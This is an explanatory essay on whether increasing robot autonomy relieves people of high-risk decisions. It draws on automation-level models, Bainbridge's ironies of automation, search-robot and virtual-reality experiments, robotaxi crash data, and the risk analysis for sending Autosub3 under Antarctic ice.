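# Does greater robot autonomy relieve people of high-risk decisions?

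## What counts as a high-risk decision, and which parts of it a robot can take over

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot senses, chooses and acts without a person's input. Engineers have been increasing it for decades in settings where people can be hurt or expensive machines lost, such as the sea floor, the surface of Mars, airliner cockpits, air defence and, more recently, city streets. Part of the appeal is that a robot that decides more for itself should leave fewer dangerous decisions to people. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have doubted since at least the early 1980s that the effect is so straightforward.

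A high-risk decision is a choice made under uncertainty in which a mistake can cause death, injury or the loss of a costly machine or mission. The uncertainty matters as much as the stakes. A car on an empty, straight road could kill its passengers by swerving into a tree, but staying on the road is not a high-risk decision because it is clearly the right choice. People planning a planetary rover's route at the edge of loose sand do face a high-risk decision. No one is in danger, but they may lose the whole mission if they misjudge the sand.

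### One decision, four functions

Consider a car that comes up behind a stopped bus, a situation that robotaxis in Austin, Texas, have met on public roads. If it is a school bus with its red lights flashing, American traffic law forbids the car to pass, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. If it is a bus that has broken down, waiting behind it only blocks the street. "May I pass?" looks like a single choice, but it contains four different jobs:

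- Gathering information: cameras or eyes pick up a large yellow vehicle, some lamps, perhaps a pair of feet below the bumper.
- Interpreting it: this is a school bus, the lamps are flashing, and children are probably getting off.
- Choosing: wait, creep past, or ask someone.
- Acting: hold the brake, or steer around.

The standard version of this division comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they could build on an older scale for the degree of automation, from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects, and examines the human operator's role under different degrees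 of automation.

Their scale usually has ten steps. On the first, the person does everything unaided. On steps two to four, the computer lists the options, then narrows the list, then recommends one option. On step five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and on step six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. On steps seven to nine it acts first and informs the person afterwards, at first always, then only on request, then only when its own program calls for it. On step ten it acts and ignores the person. A level of automation is one step on such a scale, and the important change in the 2000 model was to set the level separately for each of the four functions.

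A single number could not describe how automated the car behind the bus is. Suppose the car has remote assistance, meaning that a distant person gives it information or advice while it continues to drive itself. The car ranks near the top of the scale for gathering information and for acting. If it sends the helper a picture to find out whether the red lights are flashing, it ranks near the bottom for interpreting, at least for those few seconds. A car with a human driver and a good warning system has a different profile, since the software may interpret the scene alone while the driver decides what to do and steers.

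The level of autonomy can also change while the machine is running. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes US Air Force fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The pilot flies until the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit terrain, and then the system takes the controls.

According to the National Academies, some critics think the levels have no scientific grounding or treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, two of the researchers who developed the levels, have replied that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. But Kaber has also suggested that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, a concession that Jamieson and Skraaning welcome in their response to him. In a related criticism, Kargarnovin,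 Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of people working with AI and concluded that designs should help people and robots coordinate over time instead of simply dividing functions between them. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so the review is better evidence of the field's direction than of how large the benefit of such designs is.

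For the modest job of recording who does what, the levels seem fine. They leave open what the person's remaining share costs that person.

### What a decision costs the person who makes it

The decision burden on a person has four parts: how many high-risk choices they face, how hard each one is, how little time it allows, and how far they must answer for it. It is not obvious how to weigh these parts against each other (for example, how many easy decisions equal one that someone has to make in two seconds), so combining them into a single score would hide most of what matters.

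Autonomy can reduce the number of decisions people make while leaving them the harder ones. In an invented example, a driver meets 100 stopped buses a year and misjudges one. An autonomous car then handles 95 of the 100 by itself and refers the five hard cases to a remote helper, those in which a branch hides a lamp or the bus driver is waving traffic through. People now make 95 percent fewer decisions. If the helper gets one in ten of the hard cases wrong, human mistakes fall from one a year to one every two years. At one in five they stay at one a year, and at three in ten they rise to one and a half a year. The car's own mistakes are additional.

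People can also remain answerable for high-risk decisions while making far fewer of them. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by the previous 15 years of automation, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a small experiment in which one part of a person's load rose while another fell. In the experiment, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software partner. The two had to fetch coloured blocks from a set of rooms in a fixed order, and neither could see the other. Each student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.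 At the highest, the student gave one command, and the software chose which block to fetch next and where to look. The researchers programmed the software to carry out its tasks without errors, so that misplaced trust could not explain the results, and they let it report only that it had finished a task.

As the partner's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to manage and gave it fewer commands, but they also lost track of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were strong. The rank-test statistic was 34.2 for the burden ratings and 49.7 for the awareness ratings, against a significance threshold of 7.8. At the highest level of autonomy, the two players got in each other's way at doorways far more often and sometimes carried the same colour of block at the same time.

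The evidence for an effect on results is much weaker. Johnson and colleagues expected team performance to peak before the highest level of autonomy, and the average completion times fit that pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also report that 83 percent of the students were not at their fastest at the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75 percent. Students lost ten blocks in all, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, which fits the theory, but ten is a tiny number. The task was also a game with nothing at stake, and its designers had deliberately left out any message about where the partner was. The study does establish that having less to manage is separate from finding the system easier to understand, and that a designer can gain one by giving up some of the other.

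### Removal or remainder

On the optimistic view, every function a machine takes over is a decision, or part of one, that a person no longer has to make. Johnson and colleagues call a lower human workload both the common expectation of automation and the major motivation for it. This view has a lot of merit. When a driverless car correctly waits behind a school bus, no driver has to notice the lights, so there is no risk of a driver missing them while looking at a phone.

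But this view holds only if the machine can perform all four functions in every case it meets, or stop without causing harm when it can't. Otherwise a person must perform the missing function, and the functions depend on one another. Someone who has to choose must first gather and interpret the information, or trust whatever did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it, even though their model might look like a way to remove human decisions one function at a time.

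The classic case against the optimistic answer is a paper of five pages. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to design him out. They can automate only what they can specify, so the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody picked this collection of leftovers because it made a sensible job.
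2. The leftovers come down to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor replacement.
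4. Taking over also requires a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act at once on an alarm gets no such half hour.
5. The call comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at a moment when he has less.
6. Watching is no easy alternative. People cannot keep up attention to a display on which almost nothing happens, and if the computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person has no way to check its decisions as it makes them.

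She concluded that automation can take away the easy parts of a job and make the hard parts harder. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training that person. She also noticed that the people monitoring automated systems in her day were mostly former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would never acquire. This may be the most uncomfortable part of her argument when applied to robots, since a remote helper might never have learned those skills at all.

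The argument is coherent, but Bainbridge based it on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. She also limits it in ways that later summaries tend to omit. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends an automatic shut-down, which largely removes the takeover problem. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, she thinks no human could help, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. Her sources also include some evidence that automation can relieve people. In one pair of studies, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complicated setting of a cockpit simulator.

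So her argument applies fully only when the machine must leave some abnormal cases to a person, that person has to act before there is time to catch up on what is happening, and the system cannot safely stop and wait. An aircraft in flight is her own example of the last condition, but a car often can stop. When a robot cannot continue, it enters a safe state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as a halt at the kerb. Staying put behind a stopped school bus has almost no downside, because the law requires it anyway, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous.

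### Moving the decision instead of removing it

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a third answer, arguing that autonomy shifts human decisions to other places and times. *Our Robots, Ourselves* (Mindell, 2015) studies robots in the deep ocean, the high atmosphere and outer space, extreme environments where the most advanced robots were already working. A review of the book quotes the questions he would ask instead of "is it autonomous?": where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. He rejects the idea that technology advances in a straight line from direct control through remote control to full autonomy. He also rejects the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one, because he thinks automation tends to make the task more complex and often increases or shifts the workload.

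IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century* lists undersea vehicles, airliner autopilots and the space race among his historical cases. The clearest is the Apollo programme. CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says* reports that planners first intended the Moon missions to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passive passengers, but after much feedback the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions. The case shows people regaining a role that planners had meant to automate, but it is weaker evidence about what a machine could do today, because its computers date from the 1960s.

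Mindell's thesis also rests on an assumption, that what held for a few expensive machines surrounded by experts will hold for large fleets with very few people per robot. In its loosest form the thesis cannot be false, because somebody always designed the robot, so there is always a human decision somewhere. It is informative only when applied to the four parts of the burden. A driver behind a stopped bus has a couple of seconds to decide, while an engineer who writes the rule for stopped buses may have months, and colleagues to check the work. But the rule then applies to every bus the fleet meets, including kinds the engineer never imagined. A human still makes the decision, but moving it from the driver to the engineer relieves at least the time pressure. This is easy to miss when the two sides argue about whether humans are "still in the loop".

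For the car behind the bus, the decision can be made in several places, and one fleet may use all of them in a single day. The car can decide by itself, recognising the lights, waiting and driving on without anyone thinking about it. Designers and planners can decide in advance what counts as a school bus, how sure the car must be before it passes, and whether it should use streets with schools on them at all. An operator can decide after a hand-back, when a robot that cannot or may not decide hands the decision to a person. That person has not been following the situation, has perhaps a single camera image, and must decide when the car is already at the bus. Or the decision can stay with a monitor, who sits in the car or at a screen and is supposed to step in if the car gets it wrong. The monitor makes no decision about most buses but has only a second or two to act when the car misreads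 one.

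## Where autonomy does relieve the operator

Autonomy can relieve a person in three ways. It may leave them with fewer risky decisions, give them more attention to spare for the same decisions, or just give them less to do without changing any decision that matters. People who argue for more autonomy tend not to distinguish these kinds of relief, but their best evidence is easier to judge when the three are considered separately. That evidence comes from a treasure hunt in virtual reality, search robots in caves and on a test site, and taxis on American streets.

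### The same decisions, made better

Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, had 25 people move through a virtual city, collecting treasure while adversaries chased them. Three flying robots searched the city and marked possible adversaries on a small map in the player's view. Each treasure earned one point and each life left at the end earned three, and players began every round with eight lives. The players were between 18 and 32 years old, and all had spent at least 1,000 hours on video games. Each played ten five-minute rounds, which covered five arrangements in two versions of the city, one more densely built than the other:

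- No robots: the player relies on what he or she can see.
- Waypoint control: the player draws a path for each robot on a touchscreen. This takes four actions per robot, so twelve to redirect all three.
- User coverage control: the player shades the areas that matter, and the robots divide the search among themselves. Three actions redirect the whole team.
- Shared coverage control: the robots give equal weight to the player's shading and to their own estimate of where a search would be useful.
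- Fully autonomous coverage control: the robots use only their own estimate, and the player gives no instructions.

In all five arrangements the player, not the robots, decided which way to turn at an intersection, where an adversary might be around the corner. The experiment therefore tests whether people make such risky decisions better when the robots helping them need less attention, and can't show that autonomy removes those decisions.

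Schlafly and colleagues estimated how much attention the players had left by recording their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram. They preferred this to a questionnaire because people's ratings of their own workload are prone to bias. The heart tends to beat faster under mental load, so the researchers took longer gaps between beats as a sign of more cognitive availability, or free mental capacity. The gaps grew longer as the robots became more autonomous (F(4,88) = 5.47, p < 0.001), and players had the least capacity to spare under waypoint control. Heart rate also responds to excitement and physical effort, and the researchers attributed much of the trend to how much the players had to do on the touchscreen.

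The more interesting measure is regret, which scores each decision against the best one available. Whenever a player reached an intersection, a program called the optimal agent ran 10,000 simulations of the next six moves, using the information the player had at that moment, and estimated the expected score for each direction. The researchers then calculated:

regret = (expected score of the best turn − expected score of the chosen turn) ÷ (expected score of the best turn − expected score of the worst turn)

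Suppose the best turn is expected to gain half a point, the worst is expected to lose one point, and the player takes a turn expected to lose 0.4. The player has given up 0.9 of a possible 1.5 points, so the regret is 0.6. The calculation uses only what the player could have known, so bad luck and robots that searched the wrong street don't count against the player, and someone with poor information can still have zero regret.

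The denominator in that formula is the impact of the decision, and the researchers grouped decisions by it. In a low-impact decision, the best and worst turns were less than one point apart, while in a high-impact decision the player would probably lose between one and two points by taking one of the turns. Without this grouping, an average would have compared unlike things, because the mix of low-impact and high-impact decisions differed between arrangements. Robots that spot more adversaries also reveal more turns that could go badly. After accounting for this difference, players chose better as autonomy rose (χ² = 30.20, p < 0.001). But the analysis leaves out the decisions where players had most to lose, those with an impact of three points (the value of a life) or more.

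Better decisions mostly did not produce better scores. Scores under waypoint control, user coverage control and full autonomy were not detectably different from scores without robots (p values between 0.78 and 0.97). Only shared control raised the score (p = 0.031). The researchers think better decisions were not enough because the score also depends on the robots' performance. Fully autonomous robots left players able to think clearly, but the robots could not detect where the player wanted to go next, and the player could not tell them. Under waypoint control, the player could send the robots exactly where they would help, but giving instructions was so laborious that players often redirected only one of the three. Shared control largely avoided both problems.

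This explanation is plausible, but the result behind it is fragile. The researchers made four separate comparisons with the condition without robots. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the result for shared control would no longer be significant. The finding about regret is much firmer. Part of the relief is also from the work of instructing the robots, which operators without robots don't have to do.

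A more direct way to improve a decision is to let software make it some of the time. For *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people online to drive pairs of simulated robots through a doorway and judge which one responded with less delay. The participant and a software aid each gave an answer and a confidence rating from one to four. Using the answer with the higher confidence rating was more accurate than letting the person decide after seeing the advice. The benefit depended on calibration, meaning how well the aid's confidence tracked whether it was right. When participants revised their judgements after advice from a well-calibrated aid, 43 percent of the revisions corrected a mistake and 11 percent made a correct answer wrong. With a poorly calibrated aid, the shares were 28 and 26 percent, although both aids were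 right 70 percent of the time. The arrangement did not reduce the participants' work, because they still drove every robot and judged every pair.

### Search robots with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 missions with real robots, lasting about ten hours in all. A bad decision in a game only loses points, but these robots could fall into ditches or tangle themselves in fencing. The missions followed the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency in which teams sent robots underground to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. The robots came from the team of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which had tied for the top score in the final and taken second place on a tie-break.

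Only 12 of the 16 missions were part of the comparison between robots with and without an operator. The other four were hour-long runs through natural caves in Queensland, all with an operator in charge. From the logs, the researchers found that operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours, mostly to send them into new areas, which led to two extra finds. Although the team correctly reported only 16 of 44 objects, so little of the work was manual that the researchers wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

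They tested this at a site in Brisbane with two operators who had each done about 100 runs. Each of the three courses had 16 hidden objects, and each run used three or four robots. On each course, an operator first did a half-hour run in which he could intervene whenever he liked, then watched a second run in which the robots explored by themselves.

| Six runs in each condition | Operator could intervene | Robots explored by themselves |
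|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Unique ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average delay before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

The totals favour having an operator, but a single pair of runs on the second course accounts for most of the gap in objects found. The team with an operator found 14 objects there and the robots by themselves found seven. In the other five pairs, the run-by-run lists add up to 76 finds with an operator and 72 without, out of 80. (Those lists give the autonomous runs 79 finds in total. The published 81 seems to include two that came after time had run out.)

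In that one run, someone had added an obstacle that narrowed a passage, and the robots struggled to reach the part of the course beyond it. One operator said that a robot did get through such a narrow passage, but the software then gave it no task on the far side. He thought it only needed someone to steer it past a chair and a bit further, or to set a couple of waypoints. That decision would have been trivial for a person, but without it the robots missed half of what they might have found.

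Where nothing of the kind happened, the robots did about as well alone. On the third course, they found all 16 objects both with an operator and in the autonomous run that followed, which finished four minutes sooner. The ground there was easier to cross and the layout more predictable. In such conditions the robots could do what an expert would have done, because they shared their maps, bid against each other for unexplored areas and could pick up where another robot had left off, and the operator said afterwards that he would have done exactly the same. The researchers had also made the task easier by placing the radio relays in advance, a job the robots did only on an operator's command.

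Even when they could intervene, the operators mostly let the robots find their own way. For 70 percent of mission time they used directed autonomy, in which the robots navigate by themselves but the operator assigns tasks or marks areas as priorities. The robots ran with no direction for another 12 percent. Robinson and colleagues put teleoperation, the direct control of a robot's movements, at 7.6 percent in one passage and 1.25 percent in another. The operators used it to save time near the end of a run or to get a robot through a tight spot. They also planned ahead in ways the software did not, such as keeping robots out of a rocky playground once they had explored it, or holding a second robot in reserve.

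There were two emergency stops with an operator and three without, a difference that is too small to say much about safety and could easily be chance. The paper reports one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without, but those intervals look about twice too long. Each condition had 19 robot runs of 30 minutes, or 570 minutes in total, which gives one stop per 285 minutes with an operator and one per 190 without. The ratio between the two conditions is about the same on either count.

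Taking control can also cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. One operator recalled a separate cave run, outside the experiment, in which he and a colleague did not trust the autonomy, took over by hand and "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". He did not explain how, but other remarks in the interviews suggest possible causes. An operator sees the terrain only through what the robots send back, and he can't attend to the other robots while steering one with the joystick. Operators also didn't always have good reasons for stepping in. One admitted to intervening more on a day when he was in a bad mood, and the word "panic" came up when another described switching to manual control. The cave accident is a single recollection, so it doesn't show how often manual control causes damage, but it does count against the assumption that a decision is safer in human hands.

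The operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly lower in the autonomous runs, when they could not intervene. One said he could sit back and not "have to worry about making bad decisions", although he also found it frustrating to watch. This comes close to describing relief from the burden of deciding, including having to answer for the outcome. But he also said he had left worrying about safety to the observers who followed the robots on foot, each ready to press an emergency stop. He still had work to do, because the software raised many false alarms and a person had to confirm every find. The autonomous runs always came second, so the operators already knew the course, which may be one reason they reviewed the finds faster.

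### Driving decisions that nobody on board makes

In a driverless taxi, no one on board decides when to brake or whether a gap in oncoming traffic is big enough. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a machine taking over decisions from a person, and they have by far the most data of the cases here. The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by car insurers.

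Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor collisions involving automated cars to the federal government, while around half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. To count crashes fairly, the researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged. They then judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22 percent of the 736 remaining crashes between 2021 and 2024 met that standard. Only Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, publishes its driverless mileage, so the crash rate covers Waymo alone.

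According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Because 64 is a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent, allowing for chance alone. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. The range leaves out the uncertainty in judging which crashes people would report, which Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests may explain some of the weak result in San Francisco.

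The peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and claims 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The any-injury figure implies about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 79 to 85 percent from the counts alone. The figure for serious injuries or deaths is based on about three crashes against 58, so its interval is wider, roughly 85 to 99 percent.

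Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records and adjusts it for the streets its cars use. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate because people never report an estimated 32 percent of these crashes. That correction is debatable, but without it the reduction would still be around 74 percent. I would not rely on the exact figures, because Waymo produced them, but the insurers' researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

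The crash types give some idea of which decisions the cars make better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that used a language model to code the crash reports, compared the mix of crashes across all American operators with the mix for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' (0.23 to 0.46 times, depending on the definitions). Turning across oncoming traffic is a high-risk decision in which a driver has a few seconds to judge speed and distance. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.23).

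Two features of the comparison make driverless cars look better at driving than they are. The human benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and drowsy ones, and a sober professional would be harder to beat. Driverless cars also carry fewer people who could get hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52 percent of driverless crashes, and estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. An empty car does protect the driver who would otherwise have been in it, but the resulting drop in injuries isn't evidence of better driving.

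None of these figures isolates what remote staff contribute. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who wrote an earlier Waymo comparison, define a rider-only car as one with no human driver in the vehicle or at a distance, which rules out remote driving but not remote assistance. A crash rate measures the car and its helpers together, so it can't show how often a car requested help, how long the helper had to answer or how often the answer was wrong. A helper's good advice can improve the car's crash rate by preventing a collision, but the rate doesn't change if bad advice sends a car past a stopped school bus and no one is hit. Streetsblog lists passing school buses among the dangers that the IIHS study leaves out.

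Other companies' cars may even have had remote drivers. In the federal data, Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, entered a remote operator. Jang ran the analysis under both definitions of a driverless car because a remote operator might have been steering, which would arguably make the car human-driven.

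### What the successful cases share

The taxis provide the strongest evidence that autonomy leaves people with fewer decisions, at least for people on board, and the crash rates suggest that the machine's decisions are also better on average than the ones they replace. The search robots took over most of the steering and lowered the operators' workload, but the results were slightly worse without an operator, so they don't show that autonomy improves decisions. In the virtual treasure hunt, players faced just as many intersections but made better choices at them. Reducing workload alone did little to help those players, because fully autonomous robots freed their attention without raising their scores.

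In all three settings, the robots could finish a job without instructions at each step. The drones planned their own search, the ground robots divided the unexplored areas among themselves, and the taxis drive without a person approving each turn. This ability seems to matter more than the level of autonomy itself. A robot that does nine steps out of ten and then waits for a person may save that person very little attention, because they have to keep track of it to be ready for the tenth.

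The surroundings were also similar to those the engineers had prepared for. Waymo's cars drive without supervision only under certain conditions, and the Brisbane courses imitated a competition that the team had spent years building its robots for. When one course differed from the usual pattern by the width of a chair, the robots made half as many finds as on the previous run.

Errors were also tolerable, or someone else was there to catch them. A lost life in the game took three points off the score. Observers on foot could stop a search robot before it hurt anyone, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that in other real-world settings, nobody could have recovered the robot after similar errors. A taxi can usually stop, but a mistake in traffic can do far more harm, so its record is stronger evidence than the other two. Three settings are too few to show that each of these conditions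 is necessary, but a robot in a collapsed building would lack most of them.

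## Decisions that move to designers and mission planners

The robots that relieved their operators could do so partly because engineers had made many choices in advance. When a driverless taxi detects a dark shape on the road at night, it brakes or drives on within about a second. A human driver would decide on the spot how likely a hazard must be to justify stopping, but in the taxi that threshold is a setting people chose long before.

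### The threshold for stopping

Suppose the car's software estimates a probability p that the shape is a real hazard, such as a person lying in the road, and not a plastic bag. The car can go wrong in two ways. If it stops for a bag, it annoys its passengers, holds up traffic and may get hit from behind. Call the cost of a needless stop C_F. If it drives into a real hazard, the cost is C_M, for a missed hazard. For now, treat both correct choices as free. Then:

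expected cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C_F

expected cost of driving on = p × C_M

Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the designers think a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a hazard probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. If they think it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 percent. A car with the 1 percent threshold would drive over a shape that has a 0.5 percent chance of being a person, while a car with the 0.1 percent threshold would stop.

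Driving data cannot settle how many delayed passengers are as bad as one injured pedestrian, so someone has to choose the ratio. Because a wrong ratio can kill, choosing it is itself a high-risk decision. The designers make that decision once, and it then applies to every object the fleet encounters. Uber's engineers faced a choice of this kind when they set how readily their test cars would brake. A team that never discusses the ratio still chooses one, because any braking threshold implies one. If a car stops only when the probability of a hazard is above 5 percent, the implied ratio makes a missed hazard 19 times as bad as a needless stop.

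The rule depends on two assumptions that are often false. One is that p is accurate. If the software reports 0.5 percent for shapes that turn out to be hazards 3 percent of the time, the car will drive on when it should stop, however carefully the team chose the ratio. Nguyen and colleagues found the same calibration problem in their doorway experiment.

The other assumption is that stopping is harmless when the hazard is real. If stopping then causes a loss of C_S, the threshold becomes C_F / (C_F + C_M − C_S). With losses of 1 for a needless stop, 99 for a missed hazard and 90 for stopping when the hazard is real, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. Once C_S is as large as C_M, no probability of a hazard justifies stopping. A car on a railway crossing can be in that position, and so can an underwater vehicle beneath a glacier, which also can't hand the decision back to a person.

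### Sending a vehicle under the ice

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed submarine that follows a programmed mission. Oceanographers send AUVs under ice shelves, the floating edges of glaciers, because they have few other ways to measure how the sea melts the ice from below. A ship can't follow, and nobody can steer the vehicle or fetch it if it breaks down, so the people in charge have to decide before the dive whether to risk losing it.

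Autosub2, a vehicle operated by the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, disappeared under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica on 16 February 2005. It was beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the open sea (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). A board of inquiry could not examine the wreck, so it estimated how likely each explanation was. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) lists two equally likely causes, a loss of power and an abort command. An abort is meant to be a safety feature because it brings the vehicle to the surface, where it is easy to collect in open water, but under an ice shelf the vehicle rises into the ice and stays there.

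The board also estimated that 52 percent of the fault came from manufacture and assembly, 25 percent from maintenance, 14 percent from design and 7 percent from operations. If those estimates are about right, the people who most affected the outcome had probably finished their work before the ship arrived. The board accepted that the team's engineering was sound but considered the lack of any formal procedure for assessing risk a major weakness in management.

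The centre then developed such a procedure for the successor, Autosub3. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, describe its basis as subjective judgement and expert knowledge "as much as" hard statistics. They had little choice, since nobody can calculate a loss rate by sending hundreds of identical vehicles under a glacier. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, report how the procedure worked for an expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica that year:

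1. The centre's Director, as the vehicle's responsible owner, set an acceptable probability of losing it, taking into account what it had cost and what a replacement would cost.
2. The lead scientist listed the missions he wanted, with their distances under ice.
3. The engineers compiled the vehicle's fault history, which came to 67 faults, all from trials and expeditions in open water.
4. Eight outside experts estimated, for nearly all of those faults, how likely the vehicle would be to be lost if the same thing happened in open water, near the coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. In-house experts rated the most recent ones.
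5. The engineers combined the answers into a curve of the vehicle's chance of survival against distance travelled.
6. If the probability of loss was below the Director's limit, the missions could go ahead. If not, the team had to reduce the risk or drop missions.

The fourth step shows how much the surroundings matter. The in-house experts gave one fault from the 2008 trials a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss in open water and a 67 percent chance under an ice shelf. The outside experts disagreed widely. Their individual averages over all the faults ranged from 7 to 39 percent for an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a model for each group, instead of averaging all the estimates together.

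The curve is based on a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. Each past fault lowers the estimated chance of survival at the distance where it occurred, in proportion to its danger. For example, if 40 missions reach a certain distance and one of them develops a fault there with an 84 percent chance of causing a loss, the estimated chance of survival falls by 0.84 / 40, or about 2 percent. In the optimists' model for an ice shelf, the chance of survival dropped by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres but by only 2 more over the next 70, because hidden defects tend to show up early.

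The first results ruled out every version of the expedition:

| Missions requested | Director's limit | Estimated probability of loss, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance that would meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full programme, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full programme, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

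The Director's limits follow the same logic as the threshold for stopping. They balance the science lost by keeping the vehicle on deck when it would have survived against the loss of the vehicle if it is sent and fails. On that reading, a limit of 10 percent implies that he valued the vehicle at nine times the minimum programme, and a limit of 23 percent implies that he valued it at a little over three times the full programme.

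The team reduced the risk by redesigning an actuator (the motor that moves a control surface) that had flooded on an earlier mission, and by planning to follow the vehicle for its first few dozen kilometres, while they could still recover it, before sending it under the ice. This monitoring distance suits the shape of the curve. The way the team accounted for the redesign is more debatable, because they removed all the judgements about that mission's faults from the model, including those about a network failure that the engineers thought was only possibly a side effect of actuator or motor trouble. The calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten more short missions without a fault.

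Autosub3 successfully completed three 60-kilometre missions under the ice at Pine Island Glacier. On the next mission, it hit the ice 55 kilometres in, aborted the mission and returned to open water with a damaged nose. The planners had assumed that the seabed was fairly flat, but the vehicle had found a ridge about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to survey it.

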